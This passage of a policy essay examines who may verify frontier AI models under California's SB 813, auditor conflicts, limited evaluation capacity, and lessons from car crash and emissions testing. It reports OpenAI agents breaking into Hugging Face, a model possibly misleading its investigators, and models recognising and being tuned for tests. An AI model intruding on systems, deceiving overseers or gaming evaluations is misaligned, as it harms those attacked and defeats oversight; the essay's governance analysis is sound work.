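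BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, opposed the bill in August, shortly after legislators removed a proposed standards commission and a plan for minimum safety standards. BSA objected that the bill did not require applicants to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of their methods, and that it had no criteria for judging whether a benchmark was technically sound. OpenAI and Microsoft are BSA members, so the association has reason to resist outside audits, but the enacted text has the gaps it described. A weak verifier could gain credibility from the state's designation while using tests that leading models passed long ago. Whether that happens depends on the criteria the agency writes.

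A harder problem is that developers choose and pay the people who check them. SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, auditors may not negotiate a job with a company while auditing it, or accept an audit if they have an interest that could impair their objectivity.

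Evaluators still want repeat business under these rules. In Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

A developer might also consult several verifiers and publicise only the best result. Suppose each verifier has an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A developer that asks three has a 49% chance of getting at least one clearance (1 − 0.8³). SB 813 does not require anyone to publish the unfavourable results. A regulator could prevent this by assigning verifiers itself, or by requiring developers to report every assessment they begin.

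Limited capacity may be just as large a problem. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports on METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The investigation took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages the agents had exchanged, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Investigating an incident differs from testing a model before release, but both need a great deal of computing power, and few independent groups could have paid for the amount METR used.

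The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed federal scheme that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency, to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore have real force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to finish on time. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

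Rough arithmetic suggests that a government could manage this. If five developers each released a leading model every two months, there would be 30 models a year. At the 20 working days that the EU's code suggests for most evaluations, evaluating each model once would take 600 working days, or about three teams working all year. Covering biology, cyber and autonomy separately would take about eight teams. The cost would be small for a national government, but finding eight qualified teams at government salaries could be very hard.

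Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire private auditors. Under SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). This creates steady demand for auditors, which California's voluntary scheme may not. But an auditor who checks only compliance might confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, even if those tests were obsolete. The audits would be far more useful if the auditor also had to give an opinion on whether each test could still detect the danger.

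### Two lessons from cars

Regulators and consumer groups have long experience of updating tests for cars. Euro NCAP, an organisation that crashes new cars and rates their safety with stars, published its first results in 1997. Manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars, then the maximum, but a Volvo did so within months. A Renault was the first to earn five, in 2001. Euro NCAP has kept making five stars harder to earn. In 2009 it introduced a single rating covering safety technology and the protection of adults, children and pedestrians, and in 2020 it replaced its main frontal crash test. It now revises the scheme every three years, most recently in 2026.

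Each Euro NCAP car safety rating includes the year of the test, so buyers can see which version of the test the car took. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for adult protection in 2005 but zero stars overall in 2017, when it was still on sale. The car had changed little, but the 2017 rating had stricter requirements and covered driver-assistance technology that the Punto lacked. A regulator could likewise label AI test results with the edition and setup of the test.

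There is also evidence that star ratings reflect how safe cars are on real roads. Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall compared ratings with Swedish crash records in 2010 and found that people in five-star cars were about 68% less likely to die in a crash than people in two-star cars, although the margin of error was wide. Nobody can check a biological test for AI against real attacks in this way, because there have been almost none, so regulators have much less evidence to use when they choose a replacement test.

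Euro NCAP can announce its plans years ahead because a manufacturer that designs a car to do well in a crash test usually makes it safer. If every car earns five stars, that is good news, even if the test no longer helps buyers to choose. A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation suggests that a model is dangerous, so a developer may want a low one, and a developer that knows the tasks in advance can get one without making its model much safer. A badly chosen revision to Euro NCAP's tests also does limited damage, because the ratings only inform buyers. A car with no stars can still be sold if it passes the separate legal tests.

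Europe's emissions tests are a closer parallel, because manufacturers wanted low readings. Until 2017 the main legal test ran cars on rollers in a laboratory through the same 20-minute sequence of speeds every time, so manufacturers could tune engines for that sequence. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, measured 15 new diesel cars and found average road emissions about seven times the legal limit. The following year Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars had software that could recognise a test and cut emissions during it.

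The EU brought in a new laboratory test and added one on public roads. In the road test, a car carries portable measuring equipment for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway driving. The rules fix the permitted ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, but the route and traffic vary, so a manufacturer can't tune the engine for one known sequence. Binding limits applied to new types of car from September 2017 and to all new cars two years later. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, later cut to 1.43. Diesel cars approved under the road test have emitted far less in ordinary driving than the cars measured in 2014.

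This method partly carries over to AI. A rule could specify a range of test conditions, including tools, time limits and kinds of task, and let the evaluator draw a fresh combination each time. That would make it harder to tune a model for the test. It might also make the test harder for the model to recognise, which matters because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. But regulators cannot test dangerous capabilities in real conditions as they test cars on public roads, because the potential harm is much greater than some extra fumes. They cannot let a model attack a real hospital, for example, and even isolated tests have led to real intrusions.

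The largest difference is that AI changes much faster than car engines do. The EU took six years to get from its research centre's findings to binding limits on new types of car, and eight to cover all new cars. Though slow to arrive, the limits were still useful because engines in 2017 worked much like those in 2011 and emitted the same pollutant. Six years before December 2026, GPT-3 answered fewer than half of MMLU's questions correctly, and no model could complete an expert-level hacking puzzle.

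A car design typically stays on sale for about seven years, and Euro NCAP revises its tests every three, so the tests change at least twice while a typical design is on sale. OpenAI has recently released a leading model about every two months, a rate that would produce 18 models in three years. To revise AI tests as often relative to the life of the product, a regulator would need a new version every 26 days, but Zero Energy took five months to build.
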